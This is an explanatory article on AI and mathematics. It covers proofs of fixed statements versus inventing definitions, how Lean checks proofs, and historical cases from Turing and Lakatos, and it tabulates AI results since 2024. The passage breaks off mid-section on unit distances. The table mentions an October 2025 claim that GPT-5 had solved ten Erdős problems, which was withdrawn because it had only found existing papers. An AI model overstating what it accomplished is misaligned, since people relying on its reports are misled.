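# AI in mathematics: problems with checkable targets and problems that need new definitions

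## Two kinds of mathematical problem and how a computer checks an answer

Mathematicians prove or refute existing statements, and they also invent the concepts needed to make new ones. Since about 2024, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, most of them large language models trained on text and code, have begun to settle statements that had been unresolved, some of them for decades. In November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Whether AI can also invent new concepts is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow because the two sides mean different things by "a hard problem".

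A problem has a checkable target when its statement is fixed before anyone tries to answer it and there is an agreed procedure for determining whether a proposed answer is right. "Is 1,000,003 a prime number?" is an example. A problem needs new definitions when the main difficulty is finding the concepts needed to state it precisely or to solve it. "How fast is a falling stone moving at this instant?" was such a problem before calculus, because speed meant distance divided by time, and both are zero in an instant. Calculus provided a formalism for the problem, which is a set of precise definitions and rules that people can use to state a question and reason about it.

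A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved, for example that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A construction is an explicit object with a required property. The square with rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8 is a construction, because its rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. A counterexample is a construction that disproves a conjecture. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so someone might guess that it is always prime, but n = 40 is a counterexample because it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A bound is a proved limit on how large or small a quantity can be. For example, at most 50 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are prime, because 2 is the only even prime and 1 is not prime. The true number is 25, so this bound is correct but loose.

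### A small problem worked in full

Each of the nine points in a 3-by-3 grid has two coordinates, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic on the coordinates is modulo 3, which means that 0 follows 2. For example, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. The lines of the grid are its three rows, three columns and six diagonals, four of which run off one edge and come back in at the opposite one. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can mark without marking three on a line.

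In *The Card Game Set*, an article on the mathematics behind a pattern-matching card game, Davis and Maclagan give a rule for checking whether three points lie on a line by adding them instead of drawing them. Three different points a, b and c lie on a line exactly when a + b + c = (0,0) modulo 3. This works because the sum is zero exactly when the step from b to a equals the step from c to b, and points separated by equal steps form a line.

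Now mark (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Four points contain four triples, and their sums are:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of them is (0,0), so no three of the points lie on a line, and four is possible. A child or a program of a few lines could do this check without knowing how anyone found the points.

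Showing that five points can't be marked takes a different kind of work, because the claim covers every set of five points in the grid and no single example can prove it. One could check all 126 sets, but Davis and Maclagan give an argument instead. Suppose five marked points had no three on a line. Each row then holds at most two of them, so the rows must hold two, two and one. Call the point alone in its row P. Four lines pass through P, namely its row and three others. The other four marked points are all off P's row, and each shares exactly one line with P, so all four lie on those three other lines. Two of them must therefore be on the same line, which also contains P, and this contradicts the assumption that no three are on a line. Together with the construction, which shows that the answer is at least 4, this proves that the answer is exactly 4.

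The second half of the work can grow quickly as the number of coordinates increases. For one to five coordinates, the largest possible sets have 2, 4, 9, 20 and 45 points. Counting lines through a point gives the answer for two coordinates, and counting planes through a pair of points gives it for three. For four, Davis and Maclagan need a cleverer argument that counts the same objects in two ways and compares the totals. A straightforward extension of that argument fails for five, where the proof uses Fourier analysis, a technique that originated in the study of heat and waves. When Davis and Maclagan wrote, mathematicians had a construction with 112 points for six coordinates and a proof that 115 were impossible, so they knew only that the answer lay between 112 and 114. Nobody could have predicted from the problem's statement, which hardly changes from one case to the next, how much the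 tools would change.

### How Lean checks a proof

Four sums are easy to check, but long proofs are hard to check, and human referees miss errors. A proof checker is a program that verifies that each step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic. Lean is a widely used language with such a checker, and Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that people have written in it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates Lean to 2013. Translating a statement or proof into such a language is called formalization.

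To have Lean check the result about five points, a person starts with the statement: for every set S of pairs of numbers modulo 3, if no three different members of S sum to (0,0), then S has at most four members. Each term in it ("pair", "number modulo 3", "sum", "at most four members") is defined either in Mathlib or in the author's own file, and those definitions are built from others, down to the basic rules of the language. A person can then write the proof line by line, automated routines can fill in steps, or a language model can write the whole proof. In each case, the result is a formal object that contains every step.

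A part of Lean called the kernel checks that object. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how this works, describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The kernel is deliberately small. Even if an automated routine has a bug or a language model produces a faulty proof, the proof still has to pass the kernel's check, so people can focus their scrutiny on a small piece of code.

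Proofs start from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. Roughly, the first lets two statements that imply each other count as equal, the second lets one pick an element from any collection that is not empty, and the third lets one treat related objects as a single object, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are one fraction. An author can add more axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are true. *Axioms*, in the Lean Language Reference, gives an example in which one false axiom yields a proof that 2 = 5. Anyone who receives a proof can therefore have Lean print the axioms it depends on. Any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation. The list also shows whether the author has used a placeholder to fill a gap in the proof.

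Proofs from a source that might be trying to mislead go through a stricter procedure. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. The recipient writes the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof inside a sealed environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the recipient's file.

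Even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* states that comparator gave no protection against it. The usual remedy is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, on the assumption that they will not share a bug. But the main independent checker, nanoda, had a different, unrelated bug. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a repository about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem on whole numbers, was accepted by both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Developers have since fixed both bugs, and nobody writing Lean in the ordinary way could have triggered the one in the kernel. The episode is still a good reason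 to ask which checkers, and which versions of them, have accepted a surprising result.

The larger gap is that the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose the grid statement omits the word "different" from the condition that no three different members sum to (0,0). Adding three copies of any point gives (0,0), so only the empty set now satisfies the condition. The empty set has at most four members, so Lean will accept a proof of a line or two for a true theorem that has nothing to do with the original problem.

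Errors of this sort are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of formal problems that developers use to score AI provers. Automatic checks covered roughly 10,000 statements in 13 versions of these collections, and 398 of the resulting alarms came with a mechanical certificate of an error, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy. The versions overlap, so 398 in 10,000 is not an error rate. Lean's own conventions cause some of the trouble. Dividing by zero gives zero in Lean, and among the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, so a formula that looks right on the page may mean something else. The formal statement of a famous conjecture gets far more scrutiny than these benchmark problems, which people write in bulk, but the scrutiny has to come from people who know what the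 conjecture was supposed to mean.

Lean also doesn't check whether the definitions are worth having. One could call a set of grid points "blue" when its coordinates add up to 2, prove twenty theorems about blue sets, and have the kernel accept them all. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) observes that a proof is either correct or incorrect, while a new framework never gets a final verdict. A good framework keeps coming up and other mathematicians build it into their own work, but they leave a bad one alone.

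### Three cases

Much of the evidence on AI in mathematics makes sense only after one sorts problems into three cases. This division is the reference's own, not a standard classification.

Some problems have a fixed statement, and known tools may be enough to solve them. The bound on five grid points is one example. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved statements from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, reports that most of its conjectures have likely received little attention, so many of them are probably also of this kind.

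Some problems have a fixed statement, but experts expect the solution to need new concepts. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can read the statement, but it went unproved for more than 350 years, and Andrew Wiles had to develop numerous new tools to prove it. The Riemann hypothesis is another example. No one had proved it when *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) added a formal statement of it to Mathlib.

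Some mathematical problems have no agreed statement until somebody chooses definitions. Most problems in agent foundations, a field that seeks precise definitions of agency and related notions, are like this.

Much of the dispute depends on how people classify the middle case, problems like Fermat's Last Theorem that have a checkable target but also need new definitions. Someone who sorts problems by how an answer is judged will group the theorem with the four grid points, while someone who sorts them by where the difficulty lies will group it with the falling stone. If an AI system had proved the theorem, the first person could call the proof another success on a fixed target and the second could call it a conceptual advance, without disagreeing about any fact.

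Another difficulty is that "experts expect" is a forecast. Physics World reports that people had failed to solve one of Paul Erdős's problems for 60 years when an amateur, Liam Price, gave its statement to the model GPT-5.4 Pro, which returned a proof of less than a page. Some such problems will have been easy all along, but a sceptic who concludes this after every solution holds a view that no result could refute. It is fairer to go by what experts expected before the solution appeared, and then to look separately at what the solution contains.

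### Three claims

People who doubt that AI can do conceptual work in mathematics tend to conflate three claims. The most modest is that AI has succeeded mostly on fixed statements, which one can test by counting its results. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who tracks solutions to Erdős's problems, told Physics World in May 2026 that AI seems to do a lot better at some types of mathematics than at others, and that he knew of nothing interesting it had done in category theory, a field known for its abstraction. But any count is biased toward fixed statements. *OEIS Open* requires formal proofs, so it can only include conjectures that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), another collection used to test AI systems, also consists of statements already written in Lean. A system would score nothing on either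 for finding a fruitful new definition.

Counting solved problems cannot establish the claim that AI's solutions contain no new concepts, because a proof of a fixed statement can still introduce many new tools, as Wiles's proof did. Someone has to read the proofs and compare them with the earlier literature. Lean does not help with this, since its kernel checks a deep idea and a routine calculation in the same way. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, the number theorist Arul Shankar credited current models with original and ingenious ideas. He may well be right, and the claim may still be true, because a proof can use existing concepts ingeniously without introducing a new one.

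Another claim is that AI cannot find a formalism where none exists. This is a claim about ability, so successes on other kinds of problem do not refute it, and a lack of successes does little to support it if hardly anyone has set AI systems the task. François Charton, an engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World that "theory building is completely out of reach right now" and that he expected mathematicians to remain responsible for theoretical breakthroughs for some time. His company exists to speed up mathematics with AI, so he has little reason to understate what AI can do. But he was speaking in May 2026, before the results of that autumn, and "right now" is much weaker than "cannot". A real test would need a question with no agreed statement, a system that proposes definitions for it, and mathematicians prepared to judge, possibly years later, whether the definitions were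 worth having.

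## What definitions contribute to mathematics

Mathematicians and philosophers disagreed about how finding definitions relates to proving theorems long before AI systems proved anything. If the two are separate kinds of work, AI systems could become very good at proving without getting better at finding definitions. But systems that prove increasingly hard theorems should start to produce definitions as well if good definitions mostly come from attempts to prove things.

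### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from about 2000, divides mathematicians into those who solve problems mainly to understand mathematics better and those who seek understanding mainly to get better at solving problems. Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder, said he had almost never started with a particular goal and instead let questions emerge from reading and conversation. Paul Erdős, a problem-solver, left an enormous number of problems and much less theory. Gowers calls the division an oversimplification and says it would be ridiculous to claim that anyone only builds theory or only solves problems.

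That makes the essay weaker evidence for a separation than its title suggests. Much of it argues that problem-solving produces its own kind of understanding, in the form of loose general principles. One of his examples concerns Ramsey numbers. R(k) is the smallest N such that, whenever every pair of N points is joined by a red or blue line, some k of the points have all the lines between them in one colour. Erdős's method for showing that R(10) is more than 32 is to colour the lines between 32 points at random. There are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten of the points, and the chance that a given ten have all 45 of their lines in one colour is about 1 in 17.6 trillion. The expected number of one-coloured sets of ten is therefore about 0.000004. Since this is less than 1, some colouring must have none, although the proof doesn't construct one.

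This argument introduces no new definition, but other mathematicians learned from it the habit of trying a random example when the best one is likely to be evenly spread out. Gowers thinks that principles like this organise combinatorics the way deep general theorems organise more theoretical subjects. Some of these principles can be made exact. For example, a theorem of Endre Szemerédi gives a precise form to the vague principle that "all graphs are made of a few random-like pieces", and stating the theorem requires a definition of "random-like". Roughly, two groups of points count as random-like if the share of possible lines present between a large part of one group and a large part of the other is nearly the same whichever large parts are chosen.

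Gowers also explains why some fixed problems seem to call for new ideas. R(k) is at least 2^(k/2), by random colouring, and at most 4^k, by a simple argument. Gowers spent many months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number, and concluded that doing so would almost certainly require a major new technique. The known proof used only the surroundings of a few points, while a better one seemed to require considering the whole graph at once, and graph theory had no model for such an argument. The question stayed open until 2023. Mathematicians working on such a problem may expect to need new theory even if they have no interest in building it.

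### A question that lacked a definition

The history of the decision problem provides better evidence for a separation. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide, in finitely many operations, whether a logical formula is universally valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, logicians soon found such procedures for several restricted classes of formula. They did not need a general definition of a procedure to do this, because other people could follow a proposed procedure and see whether it worked.

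A negative answer to Hilbert's problem would have to rule out every possible procedure, so proving it required a definition of "procedure." John von Neumann could say in ordinary words in 1927 that he expected a negative answer, but he added that there was no clue how to prove it. Without a new definition, the problem had something close to a checkable target only if the answer was yes.

Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined a procedure as anything that a certain kind of machine can carry out. He modeled the machine on a person calculating on paper, who uses a limited number of different symbols, has a finite number of states of mind, and can see only a limited number of squares of paper at once. The machine reads a tape one square at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a finite table specifies what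 to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

The proof is then fairly short. Each table is a finite text, so it can have a code number. A machine is "good" if it prints digits for ever. Suppose a machine D could work out from any code number whether it belongs to a good machine. One could then build a machine H that uses D to test the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When H finds the nth good machine, it works out and prints that machine's nth digit. H never gets stuck, because D always gives an answer and good machines always produce the digit, so H is itself good. But H eventually reaches its own code number. If H is the 50th good machine, it has to work out its own 50th digit, and the only instruction for doing that is to work out its own 50th digit. H therefore gets stuck, which contradicts its being good, so D can't exist.

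Turing used this to show that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He then wrote, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted would therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do.

Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion in the same year from a very different definition, and Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions agree. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 was already enough to give the negative answer, and that nobody pointed this out until Martin Davis did in 1965. Much of the mathematics was therefore in print five years before Turing's paper, but a conclusion about every procedure still required a definition of a procedure. This suggests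 that by then the definition was harder to find than the proof.

### How people judge a definition

Turing could not prove that his definition of computability was the right one. He wrote that any argument for it must ultimately appeal to intuition, which made such arguments "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He supported the definition with an analysis of a person computing on paper, a proof that another plausible definition is equivalent, and examples of numbers that his machines can compute, such as π and e.

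The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later called this kind of work explication, which means replacing an unclear concept with a clearer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* lists his four criteria for the new concept: it should be similar enough to the old one to do its job, more exact, fruitful in further research, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. These criteria are matters of degree and can conflict. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up some similarity to the everyday word because the new classification was more useful. Carnap thought an explication could be better or worse for a given purpose, but not correct. He took the idea partly from the mathematician Karl Menger, who had given an exact definition of dimension.

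Turing's definition does well on all four criteria. A machine's table is exact, its operations resemble those of a person calculating, Turing used the definition to settle Hilbert's problem, and it is hard to think of a much simpler machine. Judging whether 1,000,003 is prime is very different, because it makes no sense to ask whether the answer is fruitful.

A definition can also show that people have been using one word for two concepts. Carnap distinguished two senses in which evidence can confirm a hypothesis. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is above some threshold, say 50%. It confirms the hypothesis incrementally if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Evidence that raises the probability from 10% to 30% therefore confirms the hypothesis incrementally but not absolutely. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible-looking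 assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Some of these assumptions are about absolute confirmation and others are about incremental confirmation, so the absurdity disappears when one keeps the two apart. The fault was in the concept of confirmation, so a cleverer proof would not have fixed it.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that the original problem often arises only from imprecise language. I think the two positions are closer in mathematics, where Strawson's objection has a concrete form.

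If someone defined "procedure" too narrowly, they could easily prove that no procedure solves Hilbert's problem, but the result would be of no interest. The only way to guard against this is to judge whether the definition is close enough to the informal idea of a procedure, which a proof checker can't do.

### A theorem credited to a definition

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning start-up, credits his proof of the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups to one definition. These groups consist of symmetries built from reflections in a space with complex-number coordinates, and each reflection has a mirror. The conjecture says that if all the mirrors are removed, the loops one can draw in the remaining space determine its shape, up to stretching and bending. The problem was a classical one in his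 field, and he calls Definition 9.3 in a separate preprint the magic ingredient of his proof. He writes that he knew the preprint's main theorem was true, and easy to prove, from the moment he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework in which he could express it.

Bessis quotes a similar account from Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, about a concept called diamonds. It took Scholze several months or more to find the name and another two or three years to write down the correct definition. He says this was by far the hardest part, harder than the proofs.

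Both accounts are recollections, and Bessis has written a book defending this view of mathematics. But he also reports that, after finding his definition, he discovered it was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in algebraic K-theory, an entirely different branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the resemblance early and reached the result before him. If he is right, a literature search could have replaced the most creative step in his proof. This counts against separating the two kinds of problem, because a problem can seem to need a new definition when it needs an existing one from another field, and it is hard to know which until someone finds the connection.

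Bessis also argues that what he calls mathematicians' honor code hides the work of finding definitions, because it gives credit for theorems but not for definitions. He never submitted the preprint with his definitions to a journal, although others have cited it dozens of times and a 700-page book uses its terminology. The paper that used Definition 9.3 to prove the conjecture permanently raised his standing. He jokes that the David who solved the conjecture is a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. He announced another theorem on the last slide of a talk but never wrote out the proof. He now thinks his claim removed everyone else's incentive to write it out.

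In his view, this system worked because theorems are so hard for people to prove that anyone who settled a big conjecture had almost certainly found a new concept along the way. If AI systems can settle conjectures without new concepts, a theorem is no longer good evidence that someone found one. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether the AI proofs actually lack new concepts.

### How counterexamples changed the word "polyhedron"

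*Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, makes the best-known case against separating the two kinds of problem. It is written as a classroom discussion about one formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1758 that the formula holds for every polyhedron. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

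The teacher in the book begins with a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. For the cube this leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, so the task is to show that a flat network always gives 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. Then remove the triangles one at a time, starting from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the face removed at the start gives 2.

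The students reply with counterexamples:

- A picture frame, made of four pieces of wood that meet at slanted joints, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.
- A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.
- A cube with a smaller cube stuck to the middle of its top face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

One response is that these objects are not really polyhedra. If we define a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, for example, the hollow cube is two polyhedra and no longer a counterexample. Lakatos calls this monster-barring and has little respect for it, since one can protect any conjecture by redefining its terms. He prefers to look for the step of the proof that each counterexample breaks. If one removes a face from the picture frame, the rest won't lie flat. On the cube with a smaller cube on top, the face where they join is a ring, and one cut across a ring doesn't divide it into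 two pieces, so the first line drawn there adds an edge but no face.

Each step that fails then becomes a condition of the theorem. The formula holds for polyhedra that can be flattened after removing a face, and whose faces each split in two when cut across. Someone who hadn't tried the proof would probably not have thought of these conditions.

The definition of a face matters just as much. Suppose someone carves the same picture frame from a single board, without joints at the corners. Its front and back are now rings, and it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. Since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, the frame is no longer a counterexample, although its shape hasn't changed. If we forbid ring-shaped faces and draw a line across each ring, the frame again gives 0, as 16 − 26 + 10, and the cube with a smaller cube on top gives 16 − 25 + 11 = 2. Which of the two objects refutes the formula therefore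 depends on the definition of a face.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a program meant to rediscover the concepts behind this formula, but it also describes the formula's later history. The corrected statement for ordinary polyhedra is V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes. A cube has no holes, which gives 2, and the frame has one, which gives 0. But "hole" was also ambiguous, and this caused trouble until mathematicians developed an exact theory, now called homology. In this theory V − E + F equals b₀ − b₁ + b₂. For surfaces like these, b₀ is the number of separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes, and b₂ is the number of pieces that close up completely. The cube gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and the frame gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The surface of the hollow cube has two pieces, which gives 2 − 0 +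 2 = 4. One set of definitions now explains the original formula and two of its exceptions, and people in data science and physics also use it.

Other definitions have a similar history. Aggarwal and colleagues mention the Abel–Ruffini theorem, which says that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians had tried for centuries to find one, and the proof required the idea of a group acting on the solutions of an equation, which turned out to matter more than the theorem. Turing also found his definition while working on a problem, the one Hilbert had posed. Even Scholze, who says he cares most about definitions, thinks that one can't find the right ones by pure thought and has to look for problems that require them. Alexander Grothendieck put more weight on naming and describing things, which he thought always comes before the proofs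 and makes them possible. The two views are compatible if a problem prompts the definition and the definition then makes the proof possible.

### Removing definitions and lemmas from a proof

A result in logic seems to show that definitions contribute nothing. An explicit definition introduces a new word as shorthand for an expression in words one already has. For example, a number is "even" if it equals m + m for some whole number m. Suppose a proof uses this word but its conclusion doesn't. If one replaces "even" with its definition throughout the proof, the definition itself becomes trivially true, every other step remains valid, and the conclusion doesn't change. So anything one can prove with the definition one can also prove without it. Turing's paper uses definitions of this sort, called skeleton tables, to shorten the tables of his machines. He says they are only abbreviations, because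 repeated substitution gives back the full table.

Replacing defined terms with their definitions can make an expression much longer. For example, given a number x(0), twenty definitions of the form x(k+1) = x(k) times x(k) define x(1) through x(20). Written out in terms of x(0), x(1) is a product of two factors, x(2) of four, x(10) of 1,024 and x(20) of 1,048,576.

One can avoid this by turning the names into variables and writing "for all numbers x(1) to x(20), if x(1) equals x(0) times x(0), and so on, then ...". This is about as short as the original, although the names survive as variables. Jeremy Avigad proved in 2003 that, in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), one can always remove definitions from a proof so that the new proof's length is at most a polynomial in the length of the old one, as long as at least two different objects exist.

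Removing lemmas, which are theorems proved on the way to another theorem, can lengthen a proof far more. One example is proving that one can climb a ladder from the ground to rung 1,048,576, given the rule that from any rung one can step to the next. Without lemmas, the proof has to use the rule once for each rung. With lemmas, one can first prove that from any rung one can go up by 2, then use this twice to prove that one can go up by 4, and so on, reaching 1,048,576 with only twenty lemmas.

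A new concept makes the proof shorter still. Call z a multiplier if, whenever one can go up by y from any rung, one can also go up by y times z from any rung. The number 2 is a multiplier, because one can make the same move twice. If z is a multiplier, then so is z times z, because one can multiply by z twice. Five short steps therefore show that 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296 are all multipliers. One can define further concepts using this one, and each new level adds another exponent to the height that a few steps can reach.

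In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove the lemmas from any proof in first-order logic. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed how much longer this can make a proof. They found families of theorems that have fairly short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow like a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, and the tower gets taller with each theorem. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. Logicians constructed these theorems as worst cases, so they don't show how much longer the proof of a typical theorem in number theory or geometry would become without lemmas.

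### Finding a proof and checking one

The result about removing definitions applies to existing proofs, and it shows that checking them requires no new concepts in principle. In practice, definitions help even with checking. Lean, for example, stores definitions by name and expands them only when necessary.

The difference in length matters much more to someone still looking for a proof. If there are two possible moves at each step, there are about a million possible proofs of 20 steps, while the number of possible proofs of 1,048,576 steps has 315,653 digits. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real searches are not blind. Finding the shorter proof also requires thinking of the lemmas, and there is no natural limit to the lemmas and definitions one could try. Still, the figures show how a change of vocabulary can make a proof feasible to find.

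A program might detect that the ladder argument repeats and handle the repetition in a way that doesn't appear in its output. Whatever lets it treat a million steps as one serves the same purpose as a lemma. So a person or program may have used new concepts to find a proof even if the finished proof contains no new definitions.

The result also assumes that the definition is already settled, so it doesn't apply to the choices that Turing and the students in Lakatos's book had to make. One could expand "computable" in Turing's theorem until only tables of symbols were left, and the theorem would still be true, but readers would no longer recognise it as an answer to Hilbert. Two people who disagree about whether the picture frame is a polyhedron will get different theorems when they expand "polyhedron", and they can't use logic to decide which one they should want.

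On balance, the evidence suggests that finding definitions differs from proving theorems much more in how people judge the result than in how they reach it. Turing, Bessis and the mathematicians who worked on Euler's formula all found their definitions while working on problems that others had already posed.

### What the historical cases imply for AI systems

These cases all involve people, who need definitions partly because of their own limits. People can't keep a proof of 100,000 lines in mind, and Bessis estimates that a professional mathematician reads a few hundred articles in a career, out of millions. An AI system that can write very long proofs has less need for short ones, and if it was trained on much of the literature, its training data is more likely to include a useful construction from a distant field. A machine may therefore be able to solve a problem without the new definition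 that people would need.

The examples are also a biased sample. Historians write about Turing's definition because it worked, and few people remember the definitions that led nowhere or the hard problems that were solved with known methods. The examples therefore can't show how often a hard problem needs a new concept. They also can't show that AI systems are unable to find definitions, since no AI system took part in any of them. If anything, Lakatos's account is encouraging for AI, because a program could also go through a cycle of conjectures, attempted proofs and counterexamples.

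But the cycle only works if the statement can change, and a checkable target is fixed. Suppose Euler's conjecture were an open problem in a collection of Lean statements today, with a definition of "polyhedron" broad enough to include the picture frame. An AI system could submit the frame as a counterexample, Lean would accept it, and the collection's maintainers would mark the problem as solved. Homology came from mathematicians who kept working on the formula after they knew about the picture frame.

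## What AI systems have solved since 2024, sorted by type of problem

Nearly every result that AI systems have added to mathematics answers a question somebody had already written down. Most of the answers are bounds, constructions, counterexamples or proofs of stated conjectures. The table lists the best-known cases up to October 2026, including one claim from 2025 that turned out to involve no new mathematics. The Erdős problems are open questions from Paul Erdős's papers, numbered as on Thomas Bloom's website.

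| Date | System | Problem | Type | Human role | State of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FunSearch | Sets of grid points with no three on a line, in eight dimensions | Construction | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring program | A program can check the set |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Kissing numbers, matrix multiplication and others | Constructions | Chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs | Programs can check the objects |
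| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten Erdős problems | Literature search | Announced the papers it found as new solutions | Claim withdrawn |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle | Erdős #728 | Proof | Rewrote the Lean proof for human readers | Lean proof |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Erdős #1196 | Proof of a bound | An amateur supplied the statement | Less than a page, so people can check it by hand |
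| May 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample | Checked, simplified and strengthened the proof | Human-checked proof and Lean proof |
| August 2026 | Internal version of Astra | Ten open problems | Bounds, constructions and proofs | Prepared the manuscripts with the model | Lean proofs for all ten |
| October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 372 families of results | Mostly full or partial answers to stated problems | Posed most or all of about 4,000 problems | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |

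### Objects that a program can check

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, combined a language model with an evolutionary algorithm and a fixed scoring program. The language model wrote short programs that each built a set of points. The scoring program threw out any set that broke the rules and ranked the rest by size, and the best programs became the starting point for the next round. A cap set is a set of grid points with no three on a line, like the four points marked earlier in the 3-by-3 grid. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) recounts that FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496.

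The addition rule from the 3-by-3 grid makes the set easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that each pair's third point is not in the set.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, also evolves programs and scores what they produce. One of its targets was the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is 6, which you can check with coins. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Anyone can check this method by expanding the algebra.

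Reports in July 2026 described a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that would be just as easy to check. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another, such as the rule that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The rates of change of the two outputs with respect to x and y are 1, 2y, 0 and 1. The Jacobian determinant is the product of the first and last rates minus the product of the middle two, which here is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. According to the conjecture, whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial rule reverses the first. In the example, the rule that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses it.

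A rule refutes the conjecture if its determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same place, because no rule can then recover both points. Anyone could check such a counterexample by expanding one determinant and substituting two points. The rule that sends (x, y) to (x², y) sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point, but it is not a counterexample because its determinant, 2x, is not constant. A real counterexample might have more variables and very long polynomials, but the calculation would still be finite.

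### How number theory produced more unit distances

The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture concerns infinitely many sets of points, so nobody could check them one by one. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. According to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), he offered $300 for a proof or disproof of his proposed answer and raised the prize to $500 in 1995.

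Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid with chosen spacing. On a grid of whole-number points, 16 points lie at distance √65 from any given point, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and the two coordinates can be swapped and their signs changed. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives every point far from the edge 16 neighbours at distance 1.

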